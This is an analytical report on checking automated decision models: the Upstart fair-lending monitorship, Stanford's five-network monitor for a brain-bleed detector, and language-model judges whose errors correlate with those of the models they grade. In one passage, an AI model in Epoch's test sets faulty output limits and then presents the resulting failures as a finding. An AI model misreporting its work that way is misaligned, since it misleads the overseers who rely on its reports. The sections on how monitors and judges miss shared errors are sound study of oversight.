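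Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. Adopting Model 2 would have meant going back to an outdated version, so Relman Colfax instead recommended that Upstart run the same search on its new model and every later update. Relman Colfax reported the update without criticism. It later explained that the safeguards for Upstart's confidential data had made its tests much slower than a company's internal ones. If an outside monitor takes longer to test a model than the model stays in use, it can still recommend a procedure, but its findings about that model come too late to affect it.

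### What a search can miss

Relman Colfax's figures imply that Upstart's model had about 1,300 inputs. The number of ways to keep some and drop others has more than 300 digits, so any search can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations. A better model may exist even if a search finds none, and if the search does find one, that model may not be the best available.

The search also covered only the first of Upstart's three steps and aimed to reduce gaps in predicted default, not in predicted early repayment. Like a bank's challenger, every version was trained only on approved borrowers, so if an earlier model had wrongly refused creditworthy Black applicants, the training data held no evidence to correct the mistake.

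### How much accuracy an alternative may lose

By the time Relman Colfax published its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all the firm's recommendations. It had improved the disparity tests it ran before each update and now searched for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. But Upstart and Relman Colfax could not agree on how much worse an error score to accept in an alternative.

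Relman Colfax based its rule on the uncertainty in that score. Upstart calculates the score by splitting its loan records into equal parts, training the model on all but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this until it has tested the model on every part. The results vary from part to part, and with five parts, Relman Colfax estimated that the average had a standard error of 10 points, meaning that a repeat with fresh data would land within 10 points of the reported average about 68% of the time. Relman Colfax argued that Upstart had implicitly accepted any result in that range by putting the model into use despite this uncertainty. Model 2 scored 4.8 points worse, which was well within the range.

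Upstart compares two models on the same parts of the data and tests whether the difference is real. The invented scores below show how the two methods can give opposite results.

| Error score | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 480 | 500 | 520 | 490 | 510 | 500 |
| Alternative | 485 | 504 | 526 | 494 | 516 | 505 |

The alternative is worse on every part, by between 4 and 6 points, so Upstart would conclude that it is less accurate and reject it. The current model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so Relman Colfax would find that 505 is within the normal range and accept the alternative. Both calculations are correct, but Upstart's tests whether there is any loss of accuracy, while Relman Colfax's tests whether the loss is large compared with the variation Upstart already tolerates.

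Upstart has the better statistical argument. The same borrowers are hard for both models to predict, so an alternative that is 5 points worse on average will usually be worse in both good and bad years. The width of the monitor's range also depends on how much testing the lender does. When Relman Colfax used 15 test results instead of five, the range shrank from 10 points to about 5, barely enough to include Model 2. The firm thought the smaller range was probably too narrow because the tests reused the same borrowers. Even so, it is odd that measuring accuracy more carefully could make a fairer model unacceptable.

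Relman Colfax has better support for its argument that small differences in the score may not matter in practice. It trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's score was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it did better on two of the five parts. However, the firm had to use a simplified version of Upstart's model. It had also chosen which inputs to remove using data that included the 2019 loans, which may have made the alternative look better than it was.

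The firm also pointed out that some lenders don't rebuild a model until a standard accuracy measure has fallen by more than 5%. A lender that tolerates such a fall in everyday use can't easily claim that the same loss makes a fairer model unworkable. Stephen Hayes, who led the monitoring team, told American Banker that if you treat a half-percent difference in a development score as the line between profit and loss, you're "probably kidding yourself".

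Upstart replied that, unlike an ordinary bank, it depends on money from banks and investors, who could take it elsewhere if the predictions got worse. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, cited the subprime mortgage crisis as a warning against caring too little about whether borrowers can repay. Upstart also said that its model approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 36% lower. That is a reason to prefer Upstart's model to a traditional one, but it doesn't show that Upstart should reject an even fairer version.

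The choice of rule largely determines whether the search has any effect. Upstart tunes its current model to do well on its own error score, so a fairer version will usually score slightly worse. Relman Colfax warned that if a lender insists on equal performance, it will rarely or never adopt an alternative, and even elaborate tests risk becoming "window-dressing". A more useful rule, which neither side's statistical test provides, would state in advance how many extra defaults or how much lost profit the lender will accept.

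Upstart said it had developed its own method for reducing disparities, called adversarial debiasing. A second model checks the first model's results for group differences, and the training process uses this feedback to reduce them. Upstart planned to use the method for approval gaps only when a ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost. Relman Colfax did not verify the method's results. Upstart also proposed a special credit program with lower rates for disadvantaged groups, but Relman Colfax and the advocacy groups declined to help design or endorse it. The monitoring ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. Relman Colfax had the expertise and independence that effective challenge requires, but it could not make Upstart accept the rule most likely to change who got a loan.

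### The trade-off at a European lender

Upstart's error score is secret, so outsiders can't judge how much 4.8 points matters. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) used a public measure, AUC, to study 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

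| Model | AUC | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple formula | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The ratio compares a marginalised ethnic and economic group with other applicants. The simple formula did not use sensitive characteristics, but there was still a gap between the groups, with a ratio of only 0.67. The neural network was more accurate but had a wider gap.

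Alcarva also tried reweighing, which gives some past cases more influence in training so that group membership and repayment appear unrelated. This raised the ratio to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 1.1 points (0.011 on the scale above). For every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the model would put about 11 more in the wrong order. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve 51% of the disadvantaged group at a ratio of 0.85, compared with 40% at the simple formula's ratio.

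The effect of debiasing on accuracy depends on which model the lender already uses. A lender using the simple formula could improve both fairness and accuracy by switching to the debiased model, but one already using the neural network would lose 2.7 points of AUC. These results come from a single lender, and the ratio can improve even as the model makes new errors, as Narla found with the Lending Club loans.

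The outcome of the monitor's rule also depends on the amount of test data. If Alcarva's lender measured AUC on 4,000 applications, the standard error would be roughly 1.1 points, and Relman Colfax's rule would barely allow the reweighed model. With 20,000, the standard error would be about half a point, and the rule would reject the model.

### Whether US lenders still have to search

Relman Colfax and Upstart were arguing about how to meet a legal duty that federal agencies have since abandoned for most consumer loans. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and that July the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact. In April 2026, the CFPB finalized a rule removing the effects test from Regulation B. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026)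 reports that the rule also added a sentence stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for that test. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the change reverses a position of nearly 50 years, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. In August, Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission has also ended its disparate-impact enforcement.

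Opponents have brought two lawsuits against the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May with three other plaintiffs, including SolasAI and BLDS, the statistical firm that worked on the Upstart monitoring. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule and that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. It predicts an appeal whichever side wins and says the Supreme Court may well decide that the Act never covered disparate impact. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Legal Defense Fund, one of the two groups that negotiated with Upstart, is representing them.

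Lenders still have some duties under other laws. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and the plaintiffs in the first suit emphasise this contrast, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). That Act covers home loans but not ordinary personal loans like most of Upstart's. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims including that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The state also objected to Earnest's use of average default rates at applicants' colleges, a practice similar to the one that first brought Upstart under scrutiny.

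Federal law still forbids intentional discrimination in all lending, so lenders have good reason to keep testing for proxies. Relman Colfax's proxy tests found no clear problem at Upstart. Its other work found the approval gap and a model that would probably have narrowed it, but for personal loans, the CFPB's rule has removed the federal requirement behind that work.

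## Five models that check a brain-scan reader at Stanford

Relman Colfax could rebuild Upstart's model because it had access to the company's data. A hospital that buys software to detect bleeding in the brain rarely gets such access, because vendors keep their models and training data secret. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI Using an Ensembled Monitoring* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that needs only the software's answers. The researchers, from Stanford's radiology department, trained five other models to look for bleeding in the same scans and counted how many agreed with the commercial software. They call the five models the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM).

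The detector is the primary model, and the other five are challengers that nobody plans to put in its place. Unlike a lender, the hospital soon gets an outcome label for every case, because a radiologist normally reads every scan, whatever the detector reports. The check has to help before that label arrives, while the radiologist is deciding how much to trust the detector.

### How five answers become one warning

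A head CT scan is a stack of images, each showing a slice of the brain. The five checkers are convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns in an image into larger ones. They work in three dimensions so they can follow a bleed from slice to slice. Each network estimates the probability of bleeding in overlapping blocks of 30 slices, then averages the estimates to give a yes or no for the whole scan.

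Fang and colleagues trained each network separately on 18,370 scans from a public 2019 competition. Two of the networks use designs from the ResNet family and three use designs from the DenseNet family. All five learned from the same scans and labels and started from settings learned on ordinary photographs, which makes them less independent of one another. The vendor has not disclosed its training data, so its detector may have learned from the competition scans too.

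Agreement is the percentage of the five networks that give the same answer as the detector. The researchers divided it into three levels of confidence, which Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* describes as green, yellow and red signals.

| Networks that agree with the detector | Detector reports bleeding | Detector reports no bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More confidence (green) | More confidence (green) |
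| 3 or 4 | Similar confidence (yellow) | Similar confidence (yellow) |
| 1 or 2 | Less confidence (red) | Similar confidence (yellow) |
| 0 | Less confidence (red) | Less confidence (red) |

If the detector reports no bleeding but four of the five networks find some, the radiologist sees only a yellow signal. The rule is strict because the networks often disagree with the detector. In the Stanford test, at least one network disagreed with 1,112 of the detector's 2,076 negative results, too many for a radiologist to treat them all as alarms.

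The researchers chose the thresholds with advice from radiologists, after reviewing the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. They do not describe a separate set of scans for this step. If they chose and tested the thresholds on the same scans, the results are probably somewhat better than they would be at another hospital.

### Results on 2,919 scans

The test used 2,919 head scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed bleeding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the detector.

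| Detector's result | Right, all five agree | Right, at least one disagrees | Wrong, at least one disagrees | Wrong, all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 632 | 151 | 39 | 21 |
| No bleeding | 847 | 697 | 415 | 117 |
| Total | 1,479 | 848 | 454 | 138 |

The two rows that Fang and colleagues label as positive and negative for bleeding give the detector's results. They can't be the true diagnoses, because the first row adds up to 843 scans and 1,315 patients were bleeding.

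The detector was wrong on 592 scans, about one in five. Of those errors, 532 were missed bleeds, or 40% of all the bleeds in the test. That is poor even for this kind of software. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial detector at Emory University missed 18.5% of bleeds across 48,208 scans, and even that was much worse than the figures behind its FDA clearance.

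The detector was wrong 8.5% of the time when all five networks agreed with it, and 35% of the time when at least one disagreed. The researchers got similar results with a second primary model, an open-source detector that found more bleeds but raised more false positives. They retrained this detector on half of the competition scans and trained the five networks on the other half, so in that test the detector and the networks had at least learned from different patients.

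The weakness is in the last column. Fang and colleagues write that the EMM failed alongside the detector in "a small percentage of cases (4%)", and Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* repeats the figure. All five networks agreed with the detector on 138 scans it got wrong, which is 4.7% of all scans, not 4%. The larger problem is that the check is meant to find errors, so its failures should be measured against the detector's 592 errors, which gives a failure rate of 23%. If those 138 had been the detector's only errors, the check would have caught none of them and the reported failure rate would still have been 4%.

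Most of the other 77% got a yellow signal, which is not a warning. The accuracy gains that the researchers report imply that red signals caught about 19% of the missed bleeds and 32% of the false positives, or roughly 120 of the detector's 592 errors (20%), which is fewer than got a green signal.

However, when the detector reported no bleeding and the signal was red because all five networks found some, the networks were right about four times in five. A bank seeing this would ask whether it was using the wrong model, but the researchers' main results do not give the five networks' accuracy on their own. Stanford could not simply replace the detector with the networks anyway, because they have no FDA clearance and the licence on their training scans forbids commercial use.

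### The scans that all six models got wrong

Of the 138 shared errors, 117 were missed bleeds and 21 were false positives, in which all six models read a bleed-free scan as bleeding. The researchers looked at the images and found that most of the missed bleeds were extremely faint or small. The false positives tended to contain something that looks like blood on a CT scan, such as a calcium deposit or a tumour.

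They also labelled 281 scans in detail and used Shapley analysis, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs, to find what produced full agreement. Blood volume mattered most in scans with bleeding. In scans without bleeding, brain size, the patient's age and the tilt of the head were the best predictors, and features that mimic blood lowered agreement.

Other detectors also have trouble with small bleeds. The one at Emory found 95.9% of large bleeds and 75.2% of small ones. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) tested four products on the same 436 emergency scans in Seoul. Each missed between 17% and 35% of the small bleeds, and none missed a large one. Buying a second vendor's detector as a check would therefore probably leave many of the same bleeds undetected. Shared failures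 also occur outside brain scans. Seven AI systems tested on orthopaedic cases in *ClinEdge* (2026) failed together more often than chance would predict.

The effect on the EMM is large. All five networks missed the bleed in 117 of the scans that the detector got wrong. If each network had missed 40% of bleeds, as the detector did, and their misses had been unrelated, all five would have missed only five or six of those scans, or about 1%.

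Full agreement thus mostly indicates that a scan is easy, and radiologists need the least help with easy scans. When a bleed is faint, a green signal beside a negative result is the most dangerous output, because it reassures the radiologist about a scan that needs a slow second look. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest training the networks on artificial scans with faint bleeds and misleading features.

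### What changes when bleeding is rare

Nearly half of the test scans showed bleeding, far more than in ordinary practice. The researchers therefore resampled them to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans showed bleeding. They assumed that a radiologist would review every scan with a red signal and always read it correctly, and compared the gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms.

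| Scans with bleeding | Gain, positive results | False alarms, positive results | Gain, negative results | False alarms, negative results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The paper sets the gain and the false-alarm rate side by side, but they are in different units. The reported numbers match the scan counts only if the gain is relative to the detector's accuracy on that type of result and the false-alarm rate is a share of all scans. The 38% gain, for example, means that the share of positive results that are correct rises from about 46% to 63%. For a fairer comparison, the next table gives approximate numbers of red signals per 10,000 scans.

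| Scans with bleeding | Positive results: errors flagged | Positive results: false alarms | Negative results: errors flagged | Negative results: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 | 90 | 230 | 110 |
| 15% | 100 | 45 | 115 | 130 |
| 5% | 115 | 15 | 40 | 140 |

The check works better on positive results as bleeding becomes rarer. When 30% of scans show bleeding, most of the detector's positive results are right, so a red signal is about as likely to flag a correct result as an error. When 5% do, more than half of the positive results are wrong, and red signals flag about eight errors for every correct result.

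Negative results go the other way. When few patients are bleeding, there are few missed bleeds to find and many clear scans on which the five networks can be wrong together. In the test, the detector missed and all five networks found about 7.6% of all bleeds. All five also wrongly contradicted the detector on about 1.5% of clear scans. If p is the share of scans with bleeding, then

share of red-flagged negative results that are missed bleeds = 0.076p / (0.076p + 0.015(1 − p))

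This gives 68% when p is 30%, 47% when it is 15% and 21% when it is 5%. The networks are equally good in all three settings, and only the mix of patients differs.

The paper's wording is confused on this point. It states that negative results showed a net benefit only at 30%, and then that the false alarms at 15% and 5% "did not exceed" the gains. Its figures show a near tie at 15% and clearly more false alarms than gains at 5%.

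The paper's results section also assigns rates to the wrong hospital departments. It matches 30%, 15% and 5% to emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients respectively, and both Stanford Medicine and Carey repeat this error. But according to the methods section, the rates Stanford measured on 8,935 scans in 2024 were 34.8% for inpatients, 9.1% for outpatients and 6.5% for the emergency department. The benefit for negative results therefore applies to inpatients. In the emergency department, only about one in four red-flagged negative results would be a missed bleed.

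That may still be worthwhile, because a missed bleed matters much more than a false alarm. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection* covers an evaluation in which the median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds for scans that a detector had wrongly flagged. If each of the EMM's false alarms added the same amount of time, 140 of them would take just under three hours, and the EMM would also draw attention to 40 missed bleeds. The stronger objection to false alarms is that radiologists who see too many of them may start to ignore alarms.

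### More training data and more networks

Fang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and the number of networks. They measured how well the EMM detected errors across all thresholds, so the results don't depend on the cutoff they chose between yellow and red.

Error detection generally improved with more training scans, but according to the paper the gains began to level off at around 10,000. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), puts that point at about a quarter of the full set, or some 4,600 scans. Where only 5% of scans showed bleeding, five small networks trained on 918 scans matched or outperformed large ones trained on the full set. The researchers attribute this to the large networks having adapted too closely to the training set, where 41% of scans showed bleeding.

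This is encouraging for hospitals, which may be able to label 918 scans but not 18,000. They may not have to do all the labelling by hand either. Chavoshi and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract diagnoses from tens of thousands of radiology reports, and it correctly identified 96% of the reports that described a bleed. A hospital would still need new labels and a new group of networks for each condition it wanted to check.

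Using four networks instead of one improved error detection, and a fifth helped on one of the two measures but added little on the other. An extra network can only reduce the number of errors that the whole group agrees with. It also reduces the number of correct results that get a green signal, so if a hospital kept adding networks, green signals would become rare.

In the policy brief, Fang and colleagues report that the networks' performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data included too few patients from some groups or differed from the patients in the test. They do not give the size of the gaps. A hospital that relied on the EMM could therefore be checking its detector less reliably for some groups of patients, and it would need a bias monitor on the EMM to find out.

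### What radiologists would do with the signals

The Stanford researchers tested the models retrospectively, on stored scans, so no radiologist saw a signal or changed a diagnosis because of one. They also measured the EMM's gains against the detector working alone, although in practice a radiologist reads the scan too and will find most of what the detector misses.

In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study at several hospitals, the radiologists found 98.9% of bleeds, including all 45 that the AI missed. If Stanford's radiologists did as well, they would overlook about five bleeds in 10,000 scans where 5% of patients were bleeding. Most of the 40 missed bleeds that the EMM flagged would have reached the final report without it.

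The AI in that study had also detected all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed. This suggests that the EMM could instead be used to support a correct positive result that a radiologist is inclined to dismiss. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who used another commercial detector. About half trusted it when its result matched their own reading, and only two of the 65 trusted it when it did not. A green signal might make a radiologist look again, but radiologists would first need reason to trust it. Where 5% of scans show bleeding, about a third of the EMM's green signals on positive results would be wrong.

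Some evidence suggests that clinicians respond to such signals. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues showed cancer specialists where a model was unsure of the outlines it had drawn for radiotherapy. The specialists worked faster and were less likely to edit the areas that the model marked as certain. Checking scans less carefully when the EMM gives a green signal would likewise save time in most cases, but it would do harm on the 117 missed bleeds. Only four radiologists in Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey admitted to looking less carefully after a negative AI result, though people sometimes misjudge their own attention.

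### Since the first test

The journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in October 2025 with much the same main results. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes a different monitor, which the same laboratory presented that December. It compares scans instead of taking a vote. A model trained on Stanford's own scans and reports converts each scan into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far that list is from those of scans that the vendor's detector had correctly cleared. If the detector clears a scan that looks unlike the others, it may have missed a bleed.

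The vendor's detector missed 206 of 567 bleeds in this test. The new monitor raised the share found from 64% to 75%, and to 81% at a more sensitive setting, recovering roughly a third to a half of the misses. That is better than the 19% that the EMM's red signals caught, though the scans were different. Carey reports only that false positives rose moderately with the new monitor.

Fang and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring vendors to support this sort of monitoring before they can sell to hospitals, perhaps with the American College of Radiology checking it through accreditation. They also propose, but have not tested, tracking the level of agreement over time, since a sudden fall could be a sign of drift after a hospital installs new scanners or starts to see different patients.

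The laboratory has also begun working with Radiology Partners, a large US radiology practice, to study AI monitoring in everyday use, according to Stanford Medicine's *Stanford Radiology AI Development and Evaluation Lab Announces Strategic Partnership*. No trial of the EMM with radiologists reading live scans appears to have been published by December 2026. Such a trial would have to count both the diagnoses radiologists corrected because of a red signal and the bleeds they missed after a green one.

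## Language models that check other language models

The five Stanford networks each produced one yes-or-no answer about a scan. A checker needs to read text if the primary model reads applicants' bank statements for a bank or letters about hardship for a benefits office. The usual choice is a second language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and follows written instructions. Researchers call this second model a judge. US bank regulators excluded generative AI from SR 26-2, so that guidance doesn't cover how a bank should set up a judge.

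A judge costs little to run and can produce written objections, which a loan officer may find more useful than a red signal. But if it makes the same mistakes as the primary model, it will approve them, just as all five Stanford networks agreed with 138 of the detector's errors.

### How one model grades another's decisions

Suppose a bank's primary model reads six months of an applicant's statements, decides whether her income is steady enough for a loan and writes a short reason. To check the decision, the bank first writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good decision. Two criteria might be that the model counted every salary payment and that it did not count a transfer between her own accounts as income.

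The bank then chooses what evidence to give the judge. If the judge receives only the primary model's summary of the statements, it can't notice a payment that the summary left out. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error that would be hard to spot from a summary. The authors' research group, Epoch AI, tested models on its own staff's tasks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that read the write-up without the settings would have had little reason to object.

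The judge can return a verdict or a score, such as the share of rubric items that the decision meets. In Epoch's October test, the two leading models met 65% of the items on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round in which none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A score therefore needs a pass mark, and a bank may also want to make some criteria mandatory, since a refusal based on a misread salary is wrong however many other criteria it meets.

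The bank then sets a threshold for human review. It might send a loan officer every decision that the judge scores below 80 out of 100. To choose that number, the bank has to calibrate the judge against human labels. Loan officers grade several hundred past decisions without seeing the judge's scores, and the bank counts how many errors and how many correct decisions each possible threshold would have flagged.

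The bank can't hand this labelling to the judge as well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. If measuring the primary model's accuracy takes 1,000 human labels without a judge, it takes at least 500 with such a judge.

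### How often both models are wrong

Let e be the chance that a model gets a yes-or-no decision wrong, and suppose that the primary model and the judge are equally accurate. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is e × e. If they always fail on the same cases, it is e. The correlation of their errors, r, measures where a real pair lies between those extremes. It equals the excess of shared errors over e², divided by the largest possible excess, which is e − e², or e(1 − e). Rearranging gives

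chance that both are wrong = e² + r × e(1 − e)

When e is 5%, this is 0.25% if there is no correlation and about 2.6% if r is 0.5. The table applies the formula to 10,000 decisions, 500 of which the primary model gets wrong.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Shared errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 475 | 475 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 144 | 356 | 356 | 71% |
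| 0.5 | 262 | 238 | 238 | 48% |
| 0.75 | 381 | 119 | 119 | 24% |

The catch rate is (1 − e) × (1 − r). For accurate models the first factor is close to 1, so the catch rate depends almost entirely on r. If both models improved until they were wrong only 1% of the time and r stayed at 0.5, the catch rate would rise only from 48% to 50%, while a bank that assumed the models' errors were independent would expect 99%.

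The formula applies to decisions with only one possible wrong answer. If the models choose among five risk grades, they can choose different wrong grades, and that disagreement raises an alarm.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate programmers write the same program from the same specification, and a voting system compares the outputs and uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

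For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a program that had already been through several million tests.

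Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than average. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine, also failed on all 323. Comparing the two might still have exposed some of these failures, because each test required 241 results and the programs could have got different ones wrong.

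The shared faults came from hard parts of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just zero. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these mistakes. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

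Language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again. Whether the new versions fail independently depends on how similar the models' errors are.

### The same wrong answers from different companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

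For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair on Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer, chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models.

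These percentages leave out the questions that only one model got wrong, so they aren't values of r. The résumé ratings give a closer estimate. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves and measured the models' errors against those ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because an unusual human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

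Kim and colleagues then had each model judge the others by marking their answers against its own. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company. The researchers therefore advise calibrating each pairing of model and judge on questions with known answers. A bank that follows this advice has to recalibrate whenever it replaces either one.

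Their hiring experiment shows how shared errors can affect job applicants. In a simulated market, up to 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been a poor fit for the job, but a good applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on the next firm's model to correct the mistake.

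In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. The firms hired more of the best applicants when each used a different company's latest model than when they chose from all 20 models at random, even though the latest models' errors were more alike. The latest models were more accurate, which in this case mattered more than variety.

### Judges that overrate similar models

A bank might hope to avoid these problems by taking its judge from another company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether that is enough. They needed a measure of similarity that accurate models wouldn't inflate, because two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. They started from an existing one called error consistency:

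error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their error consistency is the agreement above chance (0.09) divided by the most there could be (0.18), or 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals r. The researchers' own measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

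Nine language models then judged whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions were right. The judges had no answer key, much as a judge model in a bank would have none. They gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

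Some of that pattern is legitimate, because a good judge resembles other good models and should mark them higher. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and it tended to be weaker for larger judges. The experiment doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Proving that would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

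Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in all three datasets they studied. Better models make fewer errors, but if those errors are also more similar across models, a second model catches a smaller share of them.

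### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli tested whether more judges would solve the problem, using a panel of nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

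The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation (r) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A bank can't raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6, by adding more such judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

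All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges had made their errors independently, they would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a judge was sometimes marked wrong for agreeing with a large minority. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. In another test, where the judges had to choose the better of two chatbot answers, they were right far more often, but the correlation between their errors rose to 0.44.

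If a bank's primary model and judge were each wrong 5% of the time and their errors had a correlation (r) of 0.39, the judge would catch about 58% of the primary model's errors. Newer models won't necessarily catch a larger share, even though they are more accurate than the 2024 and 2025 models Kohli tested, because accurate models have tended to share more of their errors. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the average correlation rose to about 0.44.

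### Models that judge their own work

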